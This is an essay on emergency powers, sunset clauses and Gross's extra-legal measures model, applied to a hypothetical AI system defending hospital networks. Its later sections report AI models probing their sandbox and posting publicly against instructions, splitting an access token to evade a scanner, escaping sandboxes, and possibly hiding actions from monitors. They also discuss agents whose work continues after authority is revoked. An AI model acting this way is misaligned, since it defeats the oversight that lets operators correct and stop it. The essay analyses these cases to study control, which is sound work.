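France's intelligence law of 24 July 2015 set up a more secretive experiment. It allowed the intelligence services to have algorithms run on the networks of phone and internet companies to look for patterns in connection data that might reveal a terrorist threat. The algorithms examined who connected to what and when, but not the content of messages. If one raised an alert, officials could seek permission to identify the person whose data had triggered it. The press called the devices "black boxes".

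Parliament allowed the technique only until 31 December 2018. The bill came a few months after the January 2015 attacks on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and a kosher supermarket, and the National Assembly passed it at first reading by 438 votes to 86. The black boxes were its most contested part, and internet companies threatened to move their servers abroad. The end date probably calmed some critics, but the majority was so large that the date is unlikely to have decided the result.

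When the constitutional court upheld the technique in July 2015, it relied on rules that constrained each algorithm. The services could use the technique only against terrorism, the first authorisation of each algorithm lasted two months, and a renewal request had to show how many alerts the algorithm had raised and how relevant they were. The 2018 end date, which applied to the power as a whole, does not seem to have decided the court's view.

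The services started the first algorithm in October 2017, more than two years after the law. That same month, before the algorithm could have produced meaningful results, Parliament extended the experiment to the end of 2020. In December 2020, Parliament extended it by another year, while the pandemic was taking up much of the parliamentary calendar. The law of 30 July 2021 then made the power permanent and also let the algorithms analyse full web addresses.

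Three algorithms were in use by 2020. The government reported on them to Parliament, but much of the detail remained secret, so outsiders could not judge whether the algorithms had prevented anything. Members of Parliament with access to the secret material may have had good reasons to keep the technique. The public learned far less from the three deadlines than from the single deadline for the cameras.

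Two later laws extended the permanent power through experiments due to end in 2028. The first, in July 2024, let the services use the algorithms to look for foreign interference, and the second, in June 2025, added organised crime. A legislator who accepted the terrorism experiment in 2015 as a trial could not have known that two more would be built on it.

### Israel's phone tracking

Israel's pandemic tracking is closer to delegation, and its time limits had more effect. The Shin Bet, the internal security service, already held location data on the country's mobile phones for counterterrorism. In March 2020 the government wanted to use the data to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. A Knesset subcommittee wanted more time to examine the plan, so on the night of 16 March ministers instead adopted emergency regulations, which ran for two weeks.

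The regulations did not need a vote, so their short duration did not help them pass one. It may still have made the decision easier for the ministers, who could present the regulations as a stopgap.

Within days, the High Court of Justice ordered the tracking to stop unless the Knesset set up a committee to supervise it, which the Knesset then did. When the regulations lapsed at the end of March, the government continued the tracking under the law that governs the Shin Bet, with the committee's approval. On 26 April the court ruled that an emergency might justify relying on that law for a short time, but that the government would have to start passing a proper law to continue for much longer. The court thus allowed the tracking partly because it had been brief, and became less willing to allow it as the weeks passed. The tracking stopped in June, when infections were low and the head of the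 Shin Bet was himself reluctant to continue.

The tracking resumed on 1 July, when infections rose again and the Knesset passed a law lasting three weeks. Later that month the Knesset passed a longer law, which ran to January 2021, and then extended it. In October 2020 the State Comptroller, who audits the government, reported that only about 3.5 percent of the people identified by the tracking turned out to be infected, compared with about 24 percent of the contacts whom human investigators found through interviews. The tracking therefore sent many healthy people into quarantine. The comparison favors interviews a little, since patients tend to name the people they spent most time with, while phone data also picks up strangers on a bus.

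The health ministry sent those people a text message telling them to isolate, usually without anyone having looked at their case first, and they had to phone to object. Officials had approved the rule, but the phone data largely determined whom it applied to. Someone who lost a week's wages because of a poor location signal did not get them back when the law expired, which is a clear case of residual harm.

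In March 2021 the High Court ended the mass tracking. It allowed the Shin Bet's help only for patients who refused to cooperate with investigators, and the government soon stopped using it. After the Omicron variant appeared, the cabinet revived the tracking overnight at the end of November 2021 with new emergency regulations, but let them lapse within a week.

So Israel's limits mostly held, with courts and officials willing to enforce them. None of the grants became permanent, but the government returned to the tool twice after giving it up, and the last time it needed only a cabinet decision. In terms of the earlier model, Israel made several short grants, totaling about a year of tracking. A permanent power granted in March 2020 would almost certainly have lasted longer, unless the court had struck it down.

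Israel's health ministry hired hundreds more investigators during 2020, so people could take over the work when the tracking ended. French police could likewise go back to watching the screens themselves. The hospital network might lack this kind of fallback.

### An American order with no end date

In all these cases the government had to persuade a parliament, a court or a committee, and it could offer a time limit. In 2026 the American government issued an order without having to persuade anyone. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives that speed up the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies and to create or expand programmes that strengthen "AI-enabled defensive tools".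 The secretary must also make it easier for agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get these tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

The order has no expiry date, and its deadlines of 30 and 60 days only set when officials must act. The only other time limit concerns a voluntary scheme in which AI developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

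The president issued the order under his general authority over the executive branch, without declaring an emergency or asking Congress for a new power. He had no reluctant legislators to reassure, so a sunset clause would not have helped him. He or a successor can revoke the order at any time, but nobody has to decide by a particular date whether to keep it. One order can't show how often governments adopt AI this way, but it does show that adoption doesn't always depend on a time limit, and that a rule aimed at temporary emergency grants would miss some of the fastest adoption.

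The order also promotes tools without delegating authority to them. It leaves open whether they will alert a person or act alone, and that choice may fall to whoever installs the software. Many security products can already disconnect an infected computer automatically, and a hospital can often turn that function on in the settings without asking a minister or setting an end date.

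## The case for acting openly outside the law

France's camera experiment was still called temporary each time it was extended, and surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law authorizing it lapsed. Some lawyers conclude from such cases that a government in a grave crisis should not ask for special legal powers. On this view, the health minister should switch on the hospital system without an order and answer for it afterwards.

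### Locke and the burning house

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic defence of breaking the law for the public's sake in his *Second Treatise of Government*, published in 1689. He used the term "prerogative" for a ruler's power to act at discretion for the public good where no law applies, and sometimes against the law. He argued that legislators cannot foresee everything and often respond too slowly to unforeseen events. One of his examples was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading, which is much like disconnecting a ward that may not be infected.

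Locke judged prerogative by its purpose. If the ruler used it for the public good, the people had already tacitly agreed to it, and nobody needed to approve it afterwards. If he used it for his own ends, no judge on earth could stop him, and the people could only resist. Locke also worried that later rulers would claim as a right what the people had allowed a good prince to do, so the reigns of good princes could be the most dangerous to liberty.

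Gross (2003) gives the modern version of the argument in *Chaos and Rules*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He agrees with Locke that officials may sometimes have to break the law, but thinks that relying on tacit consent places too much trust in governments when they are most eager to use such powers. He wants the public's approval to be explicit, specific to the act, and given afterwards.

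McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, a New Zealand law article prompted partly by the pandemic, reads Locke differently from Gross. Locke called the public good a "fundamental law of nature", so on McCardle's reading a ruler who overrides a statute for its sake is still obeying a higher law. A court could therefore rule that the minister had acted within the law all along, whereas on Gross's reading she acts outside it and can only hope for forgiveness.

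### How exceptional rules become ordinary

Gross contrasts his proposal with two older approaches. The first, which he calls "business as usual", applies the same law in war and peace. He considers it naive or hypocritical, because governments facing catastrophe will do what they think necessary regardless of the constitution. The second, accommodation, stretches the law to fit the crisis through special statutes or flexible interpretation. The hospital order and all the temporary laws in France and Israel are examples of accommodation.

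Accommodation depends on keeping emergency rules apart from ordinary ones, and Gross thinks the separation rarely lasts. In 1988 the British government restricted the right to silence in Northern Ireland, citing terrorists who refused to answer police questions, but the restriction covered every criminal suspect there. In 1994 Parliament extended nearly identical rules to England and Wales. Many of those who objected then had said nothing in 1988, and the public was already used to the idea.

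Gross's Israeli example covers a longer period. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that Jewish lawyers there condemned as arbitrary rule. Israel inherited them in 1948. Menachem Begin called them tyrannical in 1951, when he was in opposition. Decades later, his own government reformed the detention rules but declared that the state could not give up special security measures. Most of the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote.

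Gross describes several ways this happens. Officials get used to working with fewer restraints. Governments begin each crisis with the powers they used in the last one and add to them, much as a patient needs a growing dose of a drug. Courts apply emergency rulings to ordinary cases. In 2003 he also doubted that the Patriot Act's sunset clauses would make much difference when the powers came up for review. Congress later made most of those powers permanent.

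He selected these cases, and others had the opposite outcome, such as the early American riot acts and Israel's phone tracking. But his argument needs only a substantial risk, and his proposed alternative must do better on the same measure.

### Act, admit, and answer for it

Gross calls his alternative the Extra-Legal Measures model. An official facing a grave danger breaks the law because she believes the public good requires it. She then discloses what she did, including that it was unlawful, and gives her reasons. Finally, the public decides what should happen to her.

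Gross explains why he splits the decision this way with a distinction from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether every available option involves a serious wrong. Police officers who torture a suspect to find a bomb might have a defensible answer to the obvious question and still have done something terrible. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute. He expects officers in that position to break it anyway, and he wants them to say so, because otherwise they will deny it, redefine torture or ask a judge for a warrant.

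The public can respond to an official's openly illegal act by demanding her resignation, voting her out, or letting prosecutions and civil suits go ahead. It can also ratify what she did. A legislature may pass an Act of Indemnity, which shields officials from liability for what they did in a crisis. Voters may re-elect her after a campaign in which the act was a major issue. Prosecutors may decline to charge her, a jury may acquit her, or a president may pardon her. Ratification may excuse her without making the act lawful, and it need not stop victims from obtaining compensation.

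Under Gross's model, the official remains liable if the public does nothing. The model resembles a sunset clause in that legislative inaction counts against the government. But when powers lapse under a sunset clause, the health minister loses only her future authority, whereas under Gross's model, if parliament does not act, she remains personally liable for what she has already done.

Gross argues that courts benefit too, because judges who know that officials can break the law in a true catastrophe, and answer for it, need not weaken everyone's rights in advance to prepare for one. Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court similarly wrote in 1824 that the court could consider only whether officials had broken the law, and that a legislature could indemnify them if the circumstances justified it.

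### What a doubtful pardon costs

Gross expects the model to restrain officials because they cannot be sure of ratification when they act. He gives no figures, but a rough calculation can illustrate how this would work and where it fails.

Suppose the health minister bears a cost c for breaking the law even if parliament forgives her, through hearings, lawsuits and damage to her reputation. If parliament refuses, she also suffers a penalty s. If p is the probability of ratification, the expected cost of acting unlawfully is

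c + (1 − p)·s

Let c be 20 units of political effort and s be 200. At p = 0.5, the unlawful route takes 120 units, twice the 60 units for the first six-month order in the earlier example, so she has good reason to ask for the order or do without the system. At p = 0.9, breaking the law takes 40 units, less than the order. The two routes take the same effort at p = 0.8.

The deterrent comes from the risk of refusal, and uncertainty adds to it only if the minister is risk-averse. A guaranteed refusal would deter her most, but it would also stop her from breaking the law when the stakes were high enough to justify it, and Gross wants to keep that option open.

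Gross's own example from American law shows how the deterrent can weaken. Since the Supreme Court's *Bivens* decision in 1971, people have been able to sue federal officials personally for some constitutional violations. Gross likes the logic of individual liability but concedes that successful claims are rare and that the government almost always pays on the official's behalf. An official who knows this has little reason to worry about p.

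### Captain Little and the Flying Fish

Gross's clearest historical example comes from an undeclared naval war between the United States and France. Congress had authorised the president to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships sailing to or from them. In December 1799 Captain George Little's ship and another American warship captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish-flagged merchant vessel that had just left a French port.

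In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful and that Little owed damages, though Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first leaned strongly towards excusing him. In January 1807 Congress reimbursed Little for the damages, interest and charges. The public therefore paid for an act done in its service, while the ruling and the owners' compensation stood.

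Little's case fits only part of the model. He never announced that he was breaking the law. He was following an order, and he defended the seizure in court. Adams, who had written the order, paid nothing, while Little waited more than seven years to learn whether the country would cover the damages. That risk might well restrain other captains, but it would hardly restrain presidents.

In 1815, with New Orleans under martial law, General Andrew Jackson ignored a court order and imprisoned the judge who had issued it. The judge later fined him $1,000 for contempt, and Jackson waited 29 years for Congress to refund the fine with interest. Voters had twice elected him president by then, but it is hard to tell which of his acts they were approving.

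### Tushnet's version, and the contrast with Schmitt

The American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet reached a related position at about the same time, in an article on *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Tushnet argued that officials who use emergency powers should regretfully treat them as outside the constitution, so that everybody understands how exceptional they are. In his view, judges who explain that such powers were constitutional all along make them normal.

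Gross and Tushnet both take positions close to Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu*. Jackson, who later warned that emergency powers would kindle emergencies, doubted that judges could control the army in wartime. But he thought that an unlawful military order would probably end with the emergency, whereas a judgment approving it would remain "like a loaded weapon" for any later official to use. Tushnet relies less than Gross on punishing officials and more on a legislature and public alert enough to push back.

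Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, also placed emergencies beyond the law's reach. He wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, and that no norm applies to chaos. In his account, a ruler who declares an emergency suspends the law, so he cannot break it and nobody is entitled to judge him. For Gross and Tushnet, the ordinary rules stay in force during the crisis, so an official who acts outside them breaks the law and others can hold her to account.

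Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Models of extra-legality*, also contrast the Extra-Legal Measures model with the position of political realists who think law is irrelevant when a state's survival is at stake. They quote Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, who said that the propriety of the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba was "not a legal issue". Under the Extra-Legal Measures model it would be a legal issue, and the government might have had to admit that the quarantine was illegal.

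### A black hole, or a minister in the dock

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, objects that Gross creates a legal "black hole", a space in which the state acts without law. McCardle explains that Dyzenhaus relies on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's idea that the state consists entirely of law. On that reasoning, an official who steps outside the law has no authority, so a minister who switches on the hospital system without legal power is just a private person interfering with hospital computers.

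Gross could accept most of this. The minister is liable because she has no authority, so the law still covers her conduct. It is harder to say what anyone else should do. The engineers who connect the system and the ward staff who lose their patients' records have no duty to obey her, and any who help may be breaking the law themselves. In Gross's model, one official breaks the law and asks the country for leniency, but in practice she has to persuade a chain of subordinates to take the risk with her.

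Dyzenhaus would rather have officials and judges find the law's deeper principles within emergency legislation. One of his examples is Louis Post, an assistant secretary of labour under Woodrow Wilson, who applied basic legal principles when deciding whether to deport suspected anarchists. This is an attractive example, but it depended on Post's unusual courage. Dyzenhaus also concedes to the other side that "grey holes", where legal safeguards exist but restrain almost nobody, are worse than black holes because they make lawlessness look lawful. The annual renewals of American national emergencies come close to being grey holes. Others who share the worry about normalisation, such as Bruce Ackerman, would keep emergency powers within the law and make them harder to extend.

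McCardle raises a different problem, which concerns the people whom officials harm. A court judgment publicly establishes that the state wronged someone, and it is final. If the public can later ratify the act, he argues, the judgment means less and the victim loses some dignity. This objection is weaker against what Congress did for Captain Little, when it reimbursed him and left the shipowners' award alone, than against an indemnity law that bars the claims and leaves victims with nothing.

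He also accuses Gross of assuming utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. That seems too harsh, because Gross's tragic question is meant to ensure that other moral values are still considered after the costs and benefits have been weighed.

McCardle's own proposal would let an official break a statute if a court found the act consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. The court would ask whether the crisis was imminent and obvious to a reasonable citizen, whether it threatened a rights-respecting society or the rights of many people, and whether the official had any realistic alternative. It would then weigh the answers against the rights the official had violated.

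This lets patients go to court, but it also brings back the risk that Robert Jackson feared, that a court will explain why an emergency measure was lawful. McCardle replies that citizens will keep questioning such rulings because they can argue about broad principles more easily than about technical statutes. He also thinks that courts now defer to governments on security less than they did in the 1940s. The Canadian rulings against the 2022 emergency declaration fit that view, though they came long after the powers had ended.

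### Forgiveness from frightened people

Gross relies on the public hesitating before it approves illegal acts, but a frightened public may approve them gladly, especially when the harm falls on others. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, President Lincoln enlarged the army and suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. He told Congress in July that he had acted "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify his actions. Congress approved his military measures on 6 August, early in the war.

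Gross answers that ratification usually comes after the crisis, when legislators can review events calmly, and that it forces them to take a position when they would rather avoid the issue. He accepts that nothing in the model stops a public from ratifying something monstrous. He agrees with the American judge Learned Hand that no constitution can save people who have stopped caring about liberty.

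That answer assumes that the people harmed have a say in the decision. In 1977 South Africa's parliament, for which black people could not vote, passed a law indemnifying officials who had acted in good faith to suppress unrest. The law was backdated to 16 June 1976, the first day of the Soweto uprising. Hospital patients can vote, but a wrongly isolated ward would harm few of them, and most voters would remember only that the malware had stopped.

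Forgiveness can also become routine, so that officials count on it before they act. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use physical pressure in interrogations, but left open the possibility that an interrogator facing charges could plead necessity. The attorney general soon issued guidelines on when he would consider not prosecuting, and human rights groups have complained ever since that interrogators almost never face charges. The case differs from Gross's model because necessity is a legal defence and the service did not confess to crimes.

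### What if nobody confesses?

The whole model depends on officials disclosing that they broke the law, but nothing in it forces them to. Gross notes the objection that officials who may break any law in a crisis might also set aside the duty to admit it. Even his favourite example is imperfect, because Thomas Jefferson used a private letter to admit that he believed he had no constitutional power to buy Louisiana from France in 1803.

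The origins of Section 702 are a warning. After September 2001 the Bush administration secretly collected some Americans' international communications without the court orders that surveillance law seemed to require. The *New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005, and the administration defended it as lawful. In 2008 Congress protected the telephone companies that had helped from lawsuits and created Section 702, which gave much of the collection a statutory basis. Congress thus ratified an arguably illegal measure and granted a new legal power, though the government had never admitted that the measure was illegal. Gross allows ratification to change the law if the public takes part knowingly, but here the public could not do so until the programme was exposed, four years after it began.

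The same gap appears in the international case for Gross's model. Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, applies the model to the missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, which followed chemical attacks on civilians. Most international lawyers considered the strikes unlawful. Ten states endorsed the 2017 strikes at the United Nations the next day, and only Iran, Syria and Russia called them illegal. After the 2018 strikes, more than thirty governments expressed support and twelve called them unlawful. In Westbrook's account, other states act as the public does in Gross's model, condoning an unlawful act without changing the rule.

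But the attacking governments did not admit breaking the law, and Britain insisted the 2018 strikes were legal. Approval in 2017 may also have made the larger 2018 operation easier, although two strikes after two chemical attacks can't establish that. Westbrook herself worries about the slippery slope.

### Fewer measures, or fewer lawful ones?

Gross claims that the model curbs the use of emergency powers because breaking the law has serious consequences. But he also assumes that constitutions have not greatly constrained governments in grave crises. If both are true, illegality deters officials only in moderately severe crises. In the worst crises, they would act either way, and the model would change how they describe their actions.

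The cross-country evidence also supports this, since legal hurdles seemed to matter much less after political turmoil than after natural disasters. With the earlier figures, a minister who puts the chance of ratification at 50 percent won't break the law for a benefit worth less than 120 units, but she would use a six-month order for any benefit worth more than 60. If parliament refuses to pass such orders, she won't make the delegations worth between 60 and 120 to her.

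That condition matters because Gross does not propose to abolish emergency legislation. He offers the model for extraordinary occasions and accepts that constitutional methods may suit the rest. An official who can rely on a statute has no reason to act illegally and admit it. Gross notes that American presidents since Lincoln have generally claimed that the constitution gave them the powers they needed, and that the large number of statutes has made it almost unnecessary to claim more. The United States has well over a hundred statutory emergency powers, so the model would reduce the number of measures there only if Congress repealed many of those powers. Even then, some governments would turn to decrees or ordinary regulations.

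There is a stronger argument that the model would make emergency measures shorter. An unlawful measure has no legal term for officials to extend, and every extra day adds to what the minister must answer for. By contrast, a six-month order gives her a reason to keep the system running until month six, even if the attack ends in month three. The total time under emergency authority might therefore fall even if the number of measures did not, unless parliament responds with a statute, as Congress did in 2008.

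### The hospital network without an order

Gross had police officers, soldiers and presidents in mind, so the application to software that follows extends his argument.

The hospital attack may not qualify as an emergency that justifies acting outside the law. Gross limits his discussion to violent crises such as wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks, and McCardle thinks fixed procedures can handle emergencies with predictable patterns. Ransomware has been shutting hospitals for years, and a parliament can legislate for it in advance. But suppose no law lets the AI system act alone and more wards are going offline every hour. The minister switches it on anyway and tells parliament the next morning.

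The minister can own that decision, but it is less clear who is responsible for what the system does next. Suppose she told it to stop the malware from spreading and it also cut off the dialysis unit, which nobody had foreseen. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains that legal concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to AI systems. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, says it may be unjust to hold a person fully responsible when an AI system uses criminal means to carry out their innocent command. Gross's model needs a person who says "I did this", but the minister can honestly say only that she started the system. She also can't disclose what she doesn't know, so how much she can confess depends on the system's logs.

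The threat of a refusal to ratify does not deter the software itself. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI agents lack incentives that restrain human officials, such as the fear of prison, of damage to their reputation or of an unpleasant hearing before legislators. Few participants at the workshop disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than government employees. In the earlier calculation, s is zero for the system, so all the deterrence has to work through the minister.

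The AI system also removes most of the subordinates who might have refused. To isolate wards by hand without authority, the minister would need dozens of engineers willing to break the rules. With the system, she may need only one or two. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that AI agents built only to be loyal, which they call "AI henchmen", may follow unlawful orders more readily than human employees would. If so, the need for subordinates' cooperation, an easily overlooked obstacle to acting outside the law, would largely disappear.

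Preparation causes another difficulty. Locke's official could pull down the house with whatever tools were at hand, but someone has to buy and test an AI system, and give it credentials for every hospital network in the country, weeks or months before the crisis. If parliament paid for a system able to act alone, it partly authorised the emergency use, and the minister can say so in her defence. If the ministry built that ability quietly, it was planning to break the law, which makes her plea that the crisis left her no choice much weaker.

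Ratification would also come too late to restrain individual actions. A parliament in recess would need about a week to meet and debate, and a system that disconnects one device a minute would take 10,080 actions in that time. Gross wants approval to apply to particular actions. Legislators could examine Captain Little's one ship, but they could only approve or reject ten thousand disconnections as a policy. If the system is still running when they vote, they are also deciding whether it should continue, and their resolution starts to look like an ordinary grant of emergency powers.

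### A system that refuses, and one that believes you

The system might also refuse to start. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, be designed to reject illegal orders. They argue that punishment after the fact is a weak safeguard in government because immunity rules often protect officials and the state. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which assesses the proposal, highlights their argument from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. That law assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law and are held responsible for breaking it. Software has no such duty unless legislators or developers give it one.

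In the hospital, the outcome would depend on which laws the system had to follow. Supporters of the proposal, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describe a core set of prohibitions that includes constitutional and criminal law. A health regulation that requires an engineer's approval might fall outside the core, so the system might go ahead. But interfering with computers without authority is a crime in many countries, and the minister has just announced that she has no authority. A strict system would then refuse in the situation where Gross thinks an official may have to act.

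The scholars at the Cambridge workshop did not settle how strict such systems should be, though the proceedings suggest perfect obedience is probably wrong for many laws. They discussed having a system predict how a court would rule, but that would not reproduce Gross's model either. In the case of the *Flying Fish*, a system that correctly predicted the courts would have let the ship go, while one that predicted Congress might have seized it.

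A ministry could avoid refusals by building an emergency exception into the system, but the attackers could then use the exception too. A forged message that the minister had declared an emergency might cause the system to disconnect every healthy ward in the country. A dishonest minister could also invent an emergency to use the exception.

Engineers could require a digital signature that only the minister's office can produce. This would prove who sent the order, but not that the emergency is real. Someone would also have to decide beforehand whose signature the system accepts and which rules it then sets aside. That decision would in effect grant emergency powers without a vote in parliament and possibly without an expiry date.

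## Does reversibility make delegation to AI safer?

A minister who builds an emergency exception into the hospital system may reassure herself that she can always remove it. Supporters of the six-month order think that being able to end it makes it safer, and there is a good economic argument for this.

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. A government that leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year, when it knows more, but it can't undo the clearing. Arrow and Fisher showed that an irreversible step therefore needs higher expected benefits to justify it, even if the government doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value.

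By the same logic, a choice that people can undo deserves a lower threshold. Suppose the hospital system prevents 10 units of harm a month if it works well and causes 15 units a month if it works badly, and that nobody can tell which in advance. A five-year order that nobody can revoke is worth making only if the chance of it working well, p, is above 60 percent. A six-month order lets the ministry find out, and keep the system for the other 54 months only if it works well. The expected gain is then

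6·(10p − 15(1 − p)) + 54·10p = 690p − 90

which is positive once p exceeds 13 percent.

This is the best reply to the complaint that time limits lead to more grants. A parliament that thinks the system has a 30 percent chance of working well should refuse a five-year grant but accept a six-month one. Some of the additional grants in the ten-crisis example may be of this kind, and the country would be worse off without them.

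The threshold is low only if the ministry can stop using a bad system. If parliament renews a bad system half the time, the threshold rises from 13 to 45 percent. If parliament always renews it, the threshold is 60 percent, the same as with no time limit. Lasting damage also raises the threshold. If a bad system does 500 units of irreparable damage in its first weeks, the threshold is almost 50 percent even if parliament never renews it.

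Option value can also be a reason not to delegate. If the ministry's engineers leave for other jobs while the system runs, delegating is hard to undo, while refusing the order keeps the choice open.

### Learning from a small trial

The calculation assumes that six months of use reveals whether the system works. AI companies provide some evidence for this, although they grant access to their own software for commercial reasons and not under emergency law. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and that the company first used internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring.

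In one evaluation, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest rules asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, which was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two to keep the scanner from recognising it and rejoined the pieces later.

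OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

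The pause worked, and OpenAI learned things its tests before deployment had missed. But the account is OpenAI's own, and it appeared the day before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so a few quiet weeks with one model prove little about the company's control of its other systems. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine if the command had not timed out, and a hospital might consider the same miss more severe.

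The trial was also small. A ministry under attack would probably connect the system to every hospital in the country on the first night, because a trial in three hospitals would leave the others exposed. Any faults would then appear in all of the hospitals at once, and a time limit would not cap the harm done that night.

### What it takes to undo a grant

Four things have to happen before a grant is fully undone:

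1. The legal authority ends.
2. The AI system stops, and so do its sub-agents, meaning other AI agents that it has created or given part of its task.
3. Someone undoes the effects of what they did.
4. People take the work back.

A sunset clause ends only the legal authority. Several papers from 2026 examine how agents' work can continue after their authority ends.

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that an agent can leave behind queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials (digital keys that prove permission) that it has passed to others. Suppose the hospital order expires at midnight. The ministry cancels the system's task, revokes its credential and checks that the program has closed. But at 11.50 p.m. the system had asked a network supplier to block a laboratory's machines at 2 a.m., and the supplier's software had accepted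 the job. The laboratory still goes offline at 2 a.m., even though the system no longer has any authority.

The ministry can't solve this by shutting down everything the system has touched. In Zhu and Wang's version, the remote software that holds the leftover job also serves a second client whose permission is still valid. For example, the supplier's software might be protecting the ambulance service under an ordinary contract.

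Their remedy is to record when the authority ends and require every outside service to block later actions that depend on it. The protocol also tracks work passing between services at that time. It then reports that the old authority can cause nothing more, that something is still active, or that the answer is unknown. It never treats a timeout as success.

In the tests, the late action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that ended the authority centrally but had no barriers. It failed in two runs that added barriers. The tests used no real outside providers, so they show that the design works as intended, but not that a country's hospital suppliers could operate it. The guarantee can't cover a service that offers no reliable way to check or block its pending work, and it doesn't cover undoing earlier effects.

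*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that a legal instrument state in advance whether an agent may delegate, and within what scope, since agents can create sub-agents faster than people can review them. A single revocation would then apply to every sub-agent through its credential. This should stop any work in which the credential is checked before each action. By Zhu and Wang's reasoning, though, a supplier that has already accepted a job may never check the credential again.

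### An off switch that stops working

A switch can also lose its effect while the grant is running. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a delivery network run by AI agents, in which planners issue routes, checkers verify them and dispatchers send out vehicles. At first, a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Then the checkers start keeping old routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken connections. Deliveries speed up and every agent stays within its role. The next time the supervisor withholds a region's routes, vehicles still go there. Han and Boyle call such a restriction "operable but ineffective".

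The hospital equivalent might be a daily list of infected devices. If the system needs the ministry's list to act, the ministry can stop it by withholding the list. By month four, software agents in each hospital may have saved earlier lists and begun sharing them. This would break no rule, and nobody would find out that withholding the list no longer stops the system until someone tried it.

Han and Boyle make the idea precise with two limits: a ceiling ε on the risk of a specified prohibited effect, and a floor u on useful service. An intervention J available to the supervisor is good enough if

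Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

The system stays reversible as it develops only if at least one such intervention exists at every step. In the delivery network, the supervisor could add a gate that lets a vehicle leave only with a current permit for its region, and check that the gate works before the old method fails. Turning everything off always satisfies the risk limit but fails any service floor above zero, so it is a poor way to regain control of a hospital network.

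Han and Boyle also distinguish controls that work from controls that the records can show to work. If an agent has passed its authority to another and the log omits this, the gate might still work, but the supervisor has no good reason to believe it does. A parliament that renews the order every six months would be relying on the same log. They offer a research agenda and no experiments, so it is unknown how often learning agents would bypass a restriction in practice. The problem seems more likely the longer a system runs, which is a point in favour of time limits.

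They argue that a narrow emergency stop can be justified by weaker evidence than restarting the system would need. A sunset clause ends the system's authority without requiring any evidence. This suits a system whose faults are hard to detect, but it will also stop a system that works.

### OpenAI's pauses in the autumn

OpenAI paused its work again after the July incidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. There was another escape on 20 September. A model in training that should have been offline used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run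 stopped about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked, after teams of AI agents tried to break out of the new defences and found flaws that the company fixed.

So the company was able to withdraw its systems several times, but the delay on 20 September is less reassuring. A hospital system that disconnects one device a minute would cut off 150 more in the two and a half hours between the alarm and the stop, and a health ministry has far fewer specialists on hand than OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside evaluators at METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide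 hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

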